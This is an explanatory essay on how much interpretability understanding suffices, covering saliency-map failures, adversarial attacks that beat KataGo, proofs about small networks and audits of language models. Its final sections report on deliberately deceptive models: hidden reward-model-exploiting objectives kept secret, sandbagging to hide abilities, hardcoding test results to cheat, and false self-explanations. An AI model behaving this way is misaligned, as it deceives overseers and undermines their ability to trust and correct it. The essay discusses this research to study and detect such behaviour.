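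For centuries, chess players have used approximate piece values, such as counting a bishop as three pawns. A bishop's worth depends on where everything else stands, but the rule is close enough to the truth to guide a beginner. When McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from the pieces alone, they got values close to the traditional ones. Nobody thinks AlphaZero's network works by adding up pieces. A person who knows the piece values still understands something about its evaluations, but will predict them wrongly whenever the network favors a queen sacrifice.

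*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test (2018)* supports the same approach with a different argument. Under a pragmatic theory of explanation, a good explanation is one that suits its audience, so a correct explanation can still be a bad one. For example, a list of all 46 million of AlphaGo Zero's weights would be a correct but useless explanation of why it made a move. The paper acknowledges the danger that "good" could come to mean whatever an audience happens to like, and it looks for a standard that is reasonably free of personal taste.

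Measuring performance on the end task could provide a standard for how much understanding is enough, but anyone using a simplified model also needs to know where it stops working. Chess players learn piece values together with the warning that mating attacks override them. Researchers who offer a simple model of a network usually don't know where it fails, and finding out may take as much work as finding the model did.

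### Goals that nobody can state in advance

Kim's third premise assumes that someone can measure the goal, yet by her own account people need explanations mainly when they can't. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace this need to incompleteness in how people have stated the problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but an incomplete problem statement leaves something out entirely. For example, nobody may have told a program for controlling cholesterol that patients sometimes stop taking their pills. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that nobody can list all the scenarios in which a complex system might fail.

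Kim adds in the slides that people may no longer need interpretability to check for an idea such as fairness once they have formalised it. So an explanation's success is hardest to measure when people need the explanation most.

Researchers can get around part of this by testing explanation methods on networks where they already know the right answer. In one of Kim's experiments, the pictures had captions written on them, and the researchers trained some networks with more wrong captions than others. A network could classify a picture using either the image or the caption. To find out which it used, the researchers removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell. They could then check whether an explanation was correct. If a method finds faults that researchers planted, there is some reason to trust it. But researchers plant the faults they can think of, and the worrying ones may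 be of a different kind.

When *Quanta* asked what people should do if they don't know what to ask a model, Kim said that her team was writing up a way to discover concepts automatically, and that experts in high-stakes fields usually have their own list of concepts. A doctor who treated a diabetic eye disease was excited because she already had many hypotheses about what a diagnostic model might be doing and could now test them. Relying on an expert's list works where experts know most of what matters, but it would work less well for a superhuman Go program, because the ideas that make the program superhuman are the ones least likely to be on a professional's list.

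Pure curiosity is another problem for the argument. Filan wanted to know everything that the best Go program knows, which requires full understanding. Kim would probably not object. She told *Quanta* that interpretability has one branch that studies networks as a science, down to "the gory details", and another that aims at responsible use, where she has done most of her work. Her second premise is therefore true of many goals but not all, and anyone who uses it has to say which goal they mean.

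Scientific discoveries also turn out to have uses that nobody was looking for. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay from Google DeepMind, one commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be good for before inventing them. Researchers who study only what today's goals require might never make discoveries like these. Kim would probably answer as she did in a 2023 talk, where she accepted that pushing science forward is important but said that someone who wants to cure cancer doesn't pick a gene at random and study a random aspect of it. That is good advice for someone who wants a cure, but it doesn't show that a person with no such goal is wasting their time.

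### When the missing part contains the failure

Even if a goal needs only some of the facts, a partial explanation may leave out the important ones. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that any summary short enough for people to grasp will omit the long tail of unusual cases, and that risks often arise in those cases. The paper quotes the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining leads learners to search for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions.

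How much understanding is enough depends on the kind of question. Researchers can show that a network looks ahead by finding it doing so, whatever else the network does. But to show that it will never sacrifice a winning position for nothing, they would have to rule out every mechanism that might cause it to, anywhere in the network. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for pursuing full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A commenter on his essay objected that answering even one question of this second kind may require an unmanageable amount of detail, because hidden structure anywhere in the network could invalidate the answer. This is equally a problem for anyone who hopes to get guarantees from partial understanding.

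Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, accepts this consequence. In a July 2025 interview, he said he saw no realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want, but he thought the field had still achieved things that were useful for safety. He gives up the standard of reliance but keeps that of being better off. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarises Nanda's hope as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps.

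Whether that would be enough depends on what researchers' tools miss. If they miss a concept only one time in ten, and the misses are independent, researchers will almost certainly notice a concept that the model uses ten times. But if the concept belongs to the tenth that the tools can't read, researchers will miss it all ten times. Another commenter on Gao's essay warned that training a model to stop showing a warning sign may teach it to move the same behaviour to where researchers can't see it. The unread tenth would then contain more than a tenth of the problems.

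The practical response is to make the unexplained part matter less. The factory's managers don't need to understand the 20 faults the detector misses if a second inspection catches them using a different method. This works only if the two checks fail on different parts. If each misses 20 per cent of faults independently, together they miss 4 per cent, but if both miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing.

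### Maps that barely changed

The worst case for Kim's argument is an explanation that leaves people worse off than they would be with none. The saliency maps she helped to discredit are the best-known example. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from a function simple enough to check by hand:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here an explanation based on sensitivity consists of the two weights, because they show how much the output changes when each input changes. If someone alters the weights, the explanation has to change too. An explanation of a large network should also depend on its weights, since they contain everything the network learned.

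The researchers therefore randomised the weights in two ways. In one, they randomised one layer after another until the whole network was random. In the other, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest alone. They also tested networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, so that a picture of a zero might carry the label "seven". A network can memorise such labels but can't learn anything sensible from them, so its maps should look different from those of one trained on the correct labels.

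For most methods, they didn't. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both tests. It also notes that a similarity measure sometimes registered a change that a person looking at the maps would hardly notice. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed. This popular method produces especially crisp outlines, which probably made people more confident in it.

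*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of the verdict, arguing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a handwritten digit, and one network was trained to identify the shape and another the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object the network was trained to identify, and looked clearly different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Perhaps almost any network responds to an object's outline when it is the only object in the image, so the maps look alike whatever the network has learned.

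If so, guided backpropagation can show which of two objects the network uses, which is more than its critics conceded. But for a picture of one bird, it still gives very little reason to believe that the network relied on the highlighted feathers.

Kim's 2023 talk describes another result, about a family of methods for scoring features that includes some of the most popular. One property these methods share is completeness, which means the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Kim and her co-authors proved that, in the worst case, such methods do no better than random guessing at telling whether the output would change if a feature changed slightly.

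A model that takes one input *x* between −1 and 1 and outputs *x* itself shows the reason. Its average output is 0. At *x* = 0 the output is also 0, so completeness requires the only feature to have a score of 0 − 0 = 0. But the output depends entirely on this feature, and any change to the feature changes the output. People have nevertheless taken a score of zero to mean that the model doesn't use the feature. Kim cites a paper in *Nature* that used one of these methods to help decide who was eligible for a medical trial.

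People can be misled by good methods as well. Kim quotes a study which found that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' pictures showed. In her own experiment, participants imagined working for a company that sold an animal classifier. They saw its answers and saliency maps, then decided whether to recommend it. The maps seem to have helped when the classifier had learned to rely on something irrelevant, since participants became doubtful mostly because the maps looked wrong. But when the classifier was given pictures unlike those it was trained on, participants mostly noticed the wrong answers, and some were reassured by maps that looked as they expected.

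Kim says that researchers, herself included, spent years developing these methods without a clear, measurable goal, and that with one they would have seen they were making no progress. This lesson favours her own position. If the goal is to know how the output responds to a feature, researchers can simply change the feature slightly, many times, and observe the output. She still thinks saliency maps may be useful for generating hypotheses when little is at stake.

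She is right that end-task tests would have exposed the problem sooner. But everyone who used the maps had a goal in some sense, and the maps appeared to serve it. The history therefore supports her third premise, and it is strong evidence against accepting the first two without doing the measurement.

### Three views of the field

In 2025 the question of how much understanding is enough became an open disagreement about what interpretability researchers should work on.

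Hendrycks and Hiscott want less mechanistic work and call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They compare networks to the weather, which nobody predicts by following single molecules, and doubt that anyone could summarize a model that takes up terabytes in a paragraph. Their examples of disappointing results include the saliency maps and a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different collection of texts. They also cite a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

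That overstates it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University points to cases where looking inside led to better models, such as a 2013 study in which researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build a more accurate one. The terabyte argument also applies only to a summary of everything at once, which Kim never asked for. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour finding patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to make models more honest or harder to attack. They too are betting that partial understanding is enough, but at a coarser level of detail.

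Nanda's team had spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had given up that goal and would judge its work by "proxy tasks" instead. These are tasks on today's models that give a measurable result and stand in for a more distant aim, here the safety of much more capable AI. The argument is close to Kim's, whom the team lists among its influences. The paper's main example is an audit in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic exposed misbehaviour in a language model they understood very incompletely.

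The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. For much of 2024 it worked on making them reproduce a model's activations more accurately. The error fell, but nobody could say how much a smaller error helped or how small it had to be. Nanda and colleagues say they learned much more once they tried the features on tasks. Contrary to their expectations, a classifier built on these readable features generally didn't handle unfamiliar data any better. The features were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew what they wanted to find, collecting examples and training a simple probe worked better.

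Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some readable structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think the field's successes came from the readable structure, and they are willing to ignore the rest or limit the harm it can do. Lillicrap and Kording described the same heavy tail in Go, and both groups agree that nobody has made much progress with it.

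Proxy tasks can fail in the same way as saliency maps. The team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector would score perfectly on a test full of these confessions but miss any careful deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy without achieving what they really want. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post written in response, calls the whole approach "quietly broken" because it judges tools for understanding by whether they improve a chosen measure.

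Gao argues for full understanding because he expects very capable AI to differ greatly from current models, and he wants knowledge that will carry over. He compares partial methods to fixing software by switching settings until it works again. The fix may hold, but someone who doesn't know why it worked can't tell when it will stop working. Similarly, an explanation may be enough for the models people tested it on but not for their successors, and a person who knows the mechanism is more likely to notice when conditions have changed.

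Gao also says his programme has made measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the feed-forward layers. Gao's group now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, the group replaces everything outside it with average activations and tests whether the behaviour persists. But it gets these results by training new, unusually sparse models, and has not yet shown that the method works on existing ones. Gao admits that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

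The three positions are closer than their titles suggest. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. Nanda and colleagues want reverse-engineering to continue but be tested on the same tasks as other methods, and they say their approach makes most sense for people who want results within about ten years. In a comment under their post, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change when "most people pivot quietly", and said the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable.

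The argument was still unresolved in 2026. Gao's essay drew several responses, including a January post that presents a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters and describes them in its title as uninterpreted. AlphaGo Zero's larger network is about 30,000 times that size. If models this small are still unexplained, full understanding of a Go network is a long way off, though people who share Gao's ambition would also want to begin with small models. In June, researchers reported on a workshop about applying statistical physics to ambitious interpretability.

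That year's chess research could also support both Gao and Nanda's team. Lin and colleagues traced a strong network's calculation through readable features, which is the kind of progress Gao hopes for, but their replacement layers had errors much like those that discouraged Nanda's team.

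## Finding and ruling out failures in superhuman Go programs

People who depend on a superhuman program want to know when it will fail, which is one of the hardest things to learn from a partial explanation. KataGo is a good test case. Go players started practising against it and checking their games with it in 2019, and for three years, as far as anyone knows, none of them found a reliable way to beat it. Then researchers trained a weak program that beat it almost every time.

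### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The weak program is an adversary, meaning that it was trained only to beat one particular opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained it much as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, with two main differences. First, it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own side of the games. Second, when its search reached a position with KataGo to move, it took the move from KataGo's policy. The researchers therefore needed to run KataGo's network, but not to look at its weights.

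An adversary with random weights would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version each time the adversary was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest network without search, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary secured one corner and left stones elsewhere. KataGo's network passed without clearing them away, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost on points. When KataGo passed, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it was about to lose by 86. The adversary won 99.9 per cent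 of its games against the network alone, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing while a pass could still lose it the game. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this protected version. But when the researchers repeated the training against it, they got a second adversary with a completely different strategy that worked against KataGo with or without the rule.

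| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the second adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is already superhuman with 128 simulations. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps. Of ten positions where KataGo had made its losing move after 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But an adversary that trains against deeper search learns to set traps that take more moves to play out. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

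The adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it with either colour, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked among the beginners. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and most humans who play regularly beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle. Under Elo, a player who wins 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo should be about 620 points stronger than KataGo, but the adversary is much weaker than an ordinary club player.

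### A ring of stones

The second adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones that KataGo has connected into a ring. A group has a liberty for every empty point directly next to it, and a player captures the group by filling its last liberty. In this invented example, on a board much smaller than those where the attack works, X is Black and O is White:

```
7  . O O O O O .
6  O X X X X X O
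5  O X O O O X O
4  O X O . O X O
3  O X X X X X O
2  . O O O O O .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

Black's 14 stones form a closed ring with five white stones inside and a white wall outside. The ring's only liberty is the empty point at D4. If White plays there, Black loses all 14 stones. If Black plays there first, Black captures the five stones inside, which gives the ring enough room that White can never capture it.

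In a real game the adversary sets this up over a hundred moves or more. It places a small group that looks dead, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary gradually surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and still rates itself as winning long after it has lost. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring as late as move 188 with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

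People can use the same trick. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, as both an amateur and a Go expert, so he was a strong amateur. He studied records of the adversary's games and then, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, which was based on KataGo. He also beat the program after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

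Pelrine needed to know only that KataGo misjudges rings and how to get it to make one. This partial understanding of KataGo's behaviour was enough to win. It came from an automated search and from watching games, without using the network's activations. Wang and colleagues say they didn't know about the weakness until the adversary found it.

The episode also shows how much Filan's challenge demanded. Wang and colleagues tried a version of mimic Go that reflects moves across the board's diagonal and found that it rarely worked. Someone who had passed Filan's test on the same network would have known this without playing, and would also have known about the rings.

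### Why KataGo misjudges rings

A network has to combine information from stones that are far apart, and David Wu, KataGo's main developer, hypothesizes that it may do this by passing the information from stone to stone. This process ends on a line of stones, but on a ring the information can return to where it started, and the network may be unable to detect the repetition. Under this hypothesis, the network would count the single liberty at D4 in the example above again on each trip around the ring, and the group would look safer than it is.

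This would explain why rings in particular cause trouble. But KataGo's network doesn't have to count current liberties itself, because ordinary code counts them and includes the counts in its input. If Wu is right, the double counting probably affects something less direct, such as the network's estimate of how safe the group will be several moves later.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the problem inside the network. They compared its activations on pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. One position in each pair contained a complete ring and the other a broken one, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the network and a later version trained on ring positions. When the researchers moved a stone in a position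 where the ring was already broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

The comparison is a good start, especially with that last check. But the practised network begins to diverge from the earlier one several layers before layer 26, so these channels may only carry the effects of a mistake made elsewhere. The researchers did not report overwriting the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation of the ring improved. Without such a test, we don't know whether the channels cause the failure. In chess, researchers have shown by intervention that a feature for one pawn makes Leela's network undervalue a checkmate.

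Another possible cause was the type of network. KataGo and the other programs known to have the weakness almost certainly all use convolutions, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* asked whether convolutions were the cause, and Wu had suggested that they might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

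In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, which can directly combine information from any two parts of the board. With 65,536 simulations per move, it plays at about the level of the best humans. It also misjudges rings. In one position on an 11 by 11 board, Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate correctly fell to 1.7 per cent.

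So convolutions are at most part of the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining explanation. A program that plays only itself may rarely see a ring in danger and so never learn to judge one. This is also a hypothesis, and they don't rule out a more general limitation of deep learning.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. He spent several hours choosing them from the adversary's games, and about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from one. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 400 games against the new network with 1,600 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47 per cent of games against the network with 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different ring.

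Tseng and colleagues continued this contest by attacking two later KataGo networks and two programs of their own. Their programs were the transformer and a version of KataGo that they had trained for nine rounds, each against a new adversary trained to beat the previous round's version.

| Program | Earlier adversary's wins | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (1,600 simulations) | 47% (4,096) |
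| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of practice | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) |
| Transformer program | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Every defence worked against the attack it was meant for but failed against a new one. The new attacks also took far less computing than training KataGo. Adapting an existing adversary to attack the May 2024 network took 293 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's training. The network lost 56 per cent of its games to the adapted adversary, even with 65,536 simulations per move.

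All the new adversaries in the table attack rings. They differ in the ring's size and position and in the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all. The networks learned to handle the rings they had practised on but didn't generalise well to others. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. The surrounded ring is an example of the reverse, since beginners can learn to recognise one and KataGo, at least up to May 2024, had not learned to.

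*Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' summary of their work, describes a new attack that does not involve rings, called the "gift attack". KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two, apparently so that it can take one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid, and a group that KataGo had all but captured survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. The adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 512 simulations, though far fewer when KataGo searched more deeply. After Wu added positions from these games to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games.

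Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if there is no point in any of its games where an ordinary player could take over and reliably get a much better result. All these programs fail that standard. KataGo with search is superhuman in the usual sense, but when it plays these adversaries, an amateur could take over at the right moment and save the game nearly every time.

The latest network they tested dates from May 2024, the same month KataGo's developers began releasing larger ones. As of October 2026, there seem to be no published tests of later networks, so nobody outside the project can say with confidence how robust KataGo is now. Results up to 2024 suggest that a newly trained adversary would still find a weakness, but this is a guess.

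### One failure and all failures

One loss is enough to prove that KataGo has a weakness, but no number of wins can prove that it has none. The nine-round version of KataGo shows how misleading a failed attack can be. Two of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against it won 81 and 91 per cent of games when it used 512 simulations, but only 4 and 5 per cent when it used 4,096. If the researchers had stopped there, deeper search would have looked like a fairly good defence. But another adversary won 59 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations and 42 per cent when it used 65,536.

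Whether an adversary finds a weakness seems to depend partly on luck. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred days' worth of computing before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. When researchers stop a stalled training run, they can't tell whether there was no weakness to find or they stopped too early.

The alternative is to test every position, which is impossible. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172, the figure Wang and colleagues give for the number of possible states. Many are illegal because they contain stones without liberties, which leaves about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. If a billion computers had each tested a billion positions per second since the beginning of the universe, they would have covered about 4 × 10^35. Each test would also need a correct answer to compare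 against, which nobody has for most positions.

People can sometimes rule out a failure without testing or understanding the network, by limiting what the program does with the network's output. For example, the rule against early passing works whatever the network's weights are, because ordinary code can determine exactly which areas are permanently safe. However, the rule makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, and Wang and colleagues report that it also introduced a new vulnerability. Programmers could perhaps write a similar check for endangered rings, as they have for ladders, which KataGo's network also used to misjudge. But they can write such checks only for failures they already know about.

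### Proofs that use an explanation

A mathematical proof can cover every case without testing each one. Programmers can't prove much about a Go network while they treat it as a black box, but an explanation of how it works might help them prove more. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task small enough that every input could be checked. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to give the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64^4 (16,777,216) possible inputs.

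The researchers studied one network in detail and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. Each network has a single attention head that gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 12, 10, 9, 5, 12 gets about 90 per cent of the weight, 10 gets 8 per cent, 9 gets 2 per cent and 5 gets almost nothing, so the network answers 12.

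Each of their proofs consists of a calculation on the network's weights that produces a number, such as 0.95, and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
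| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full account of how the head weighs and copies numbers | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Brute force runs the network on every input. The cubic proof needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers, because the researchers can show that the network's results on these limit how badly it can do on the rest. The proof takes about four million times less calculation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is only 4.6 percentage points lower. The difference in calculation would grow with the range of numbers. If the numbers ran up to 127 instead of 63, brute force would take 32 times as long, the cubic proof about eight times and the sub-cubic proof about four.

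The network is equally accurate in all three rows, but the guarantee gets weaker. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof must use the worst case. This test is stricter than the one Gao's group uses, which fills the gaps with average activations. An explanation that is nearly right can pass the averaging test and still give a poor guarantee. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and found some evidence that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

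Researchers can therefore also use the method to score explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for comparing explanations from any source, because a good explanation should yield a high guarantee from a short calculation. It cites two other papers, from 2024 and 2025, that use the method.

### From four numbers to a Go board

Gross and colleagues' networks have 8,320 weights each, in one layer. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 46.6 million weights, over 5,000 times as many, in about 40 layers. The number of layers may be a more serious obstacle than the number of weights. Gross and colleagues treat the parts of a network with no apparent structure as noise, and they found that the worst-case errors from these parts compound from one component to the next. If the unexplained part of each layer could at worst double the error it receives, the error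 could grow a trillionfold over 40 layers, and the guarantee would be useless even if the real errors were tiny. These proofs also cover only a network, and a proof about the full system would have to cover the search as well.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do. "Return the largest number" is exact, but nobody can specify the best move in Go that way. It would be easier to state a narrower claim, such as that KataGo's value never favours a player whose large ring is about to be captured. Ordinary code can recognise a ring and count its liberties. But KataGo usually makes its decisive mistake several moves before the capture, so a useful claim would also have to specify when a ring is in danger. Researchers also lack an account of how the network judges rings, which they would need to prove the claim with a short calculation.

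People did well at several goals without such an account. Wang and colleagues found the weakness, Pelrine learned to exploit it, and Wu trained KataGo to resist each attack he knew about. Anyone who analyses games with KataGo can now benefit from ignoring its evaluation of a surrounded ring. But people still can't rely on KataGo never to lose a won game, because nobody knows what other weaknesses it has.

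A more modest, intermediate goal is to predict the next variation of a known weakness. Tseng and colleagues had to train a new adversary each time to find out which rings a network still misjudged. Someone who identified the mechanism behind the mistake and confirmed it with interventions should be able to list those rings in advance and check the list with a few games.

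## What partial understanding has been enough for in language models

Most tests of whether partial understanding is enough now use language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude. These models write software and advise people, so their mistakes can matter more than a game lost because KataGo misjudged a ring of stones. Their developers also have to decide whether each new model is safe to release.

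### Looking for a planted objective

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model was meant to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to keep this secret. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

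How much of this success came from interpretability is less clear. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' success to inspecting active features. But in a later online discussion, Marks said that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had also worked well in his game. He took this mostly as a sign that interpretability is less necessary than he had thought, because people can learn a lot from the training data without it. So a list of features may have been enough to find the objective, but it probably wasn't required.

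The game was also easy in one respect, because it included no innocent models that a team could wrongly accuse. The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include them. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models. Linear probes gave better evidence than reading the models' answers, but they also raised false alarms about innocent models with odd habits.

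The auditors were better at recovering the models' full abilities than at detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagging model to its full ability. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it couldn't reliably show which ones were. But someone who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term measure.

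An Anthropic auditing agent that could chat with Marks's model, analyse data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make a replica of the model describe itself. An introspection adapter is a small addition to a model's weights, trained on many models with known habits so that each model reports its own habit when asked. Over 100 questions, the replica reported 16 of its 52 known habits with the adapter and two without it. It had picked up one of the 16 without direct training. Its answers never mentioned trying to get high scores from reward models. The 16 reports would justify delaying a release,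 but they wouldn't be enough to repair the model, because developers could remove all 16 habits and leave the objective that connects them.

### Fifty-six models with known secrets

Testing auditing tools on one model can't show which of them work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each behaviour into four models, using a different method for each. They also trained the models not to confess. Another language model acted as the auditor, questioning each model and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, a fairly generous standard.

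The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the target's activations. It had another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. One intervention that pushed the activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because it also produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

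Sparse autoencoders did help in particular cases. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. When the auditor could only chat with the model, it discovered this in just one of 16 attempts. When it could also see autoencoder features related to AI regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. Two tools that needed no access to the model's activations succeeded in 15.

In another case, the auditor missed that a model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The model's active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with general questions about coding and puzzles. A correct label for the feature wasn't enough, because the auditor still had to guess what the model did with that kind of problem.

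For the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even this may overstate how much the tools would help in real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues added each behaviour to a finished model, and Szablewski and colleagues found that how a behaviour is planted strongly affects how easily tools can find it. They trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how often different versions showed the same quirk. Quirks were often harder to find when they had been mixed into the model's original training, and usually much harder when the model had picked them up by imitating another model's answers. These models had only about a billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest models, but a tool's score on planted behaviours is evidently a poor guide to how well it would find behaviours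 that nobody planted.

### Predicting a model that may misdescribe itself

Auditors can ask a language model for its reasons, which they can't do with KataGo. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking inside a model reveals anything that questioning it doesn't. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might approve a request only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input had ten properties, and each rule used one to four of them. Some models also learned to explain their rule correctly, others learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves.

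An auditor saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. The table shows how often the auditor was right.

| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | Untrained to explain | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
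| Relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

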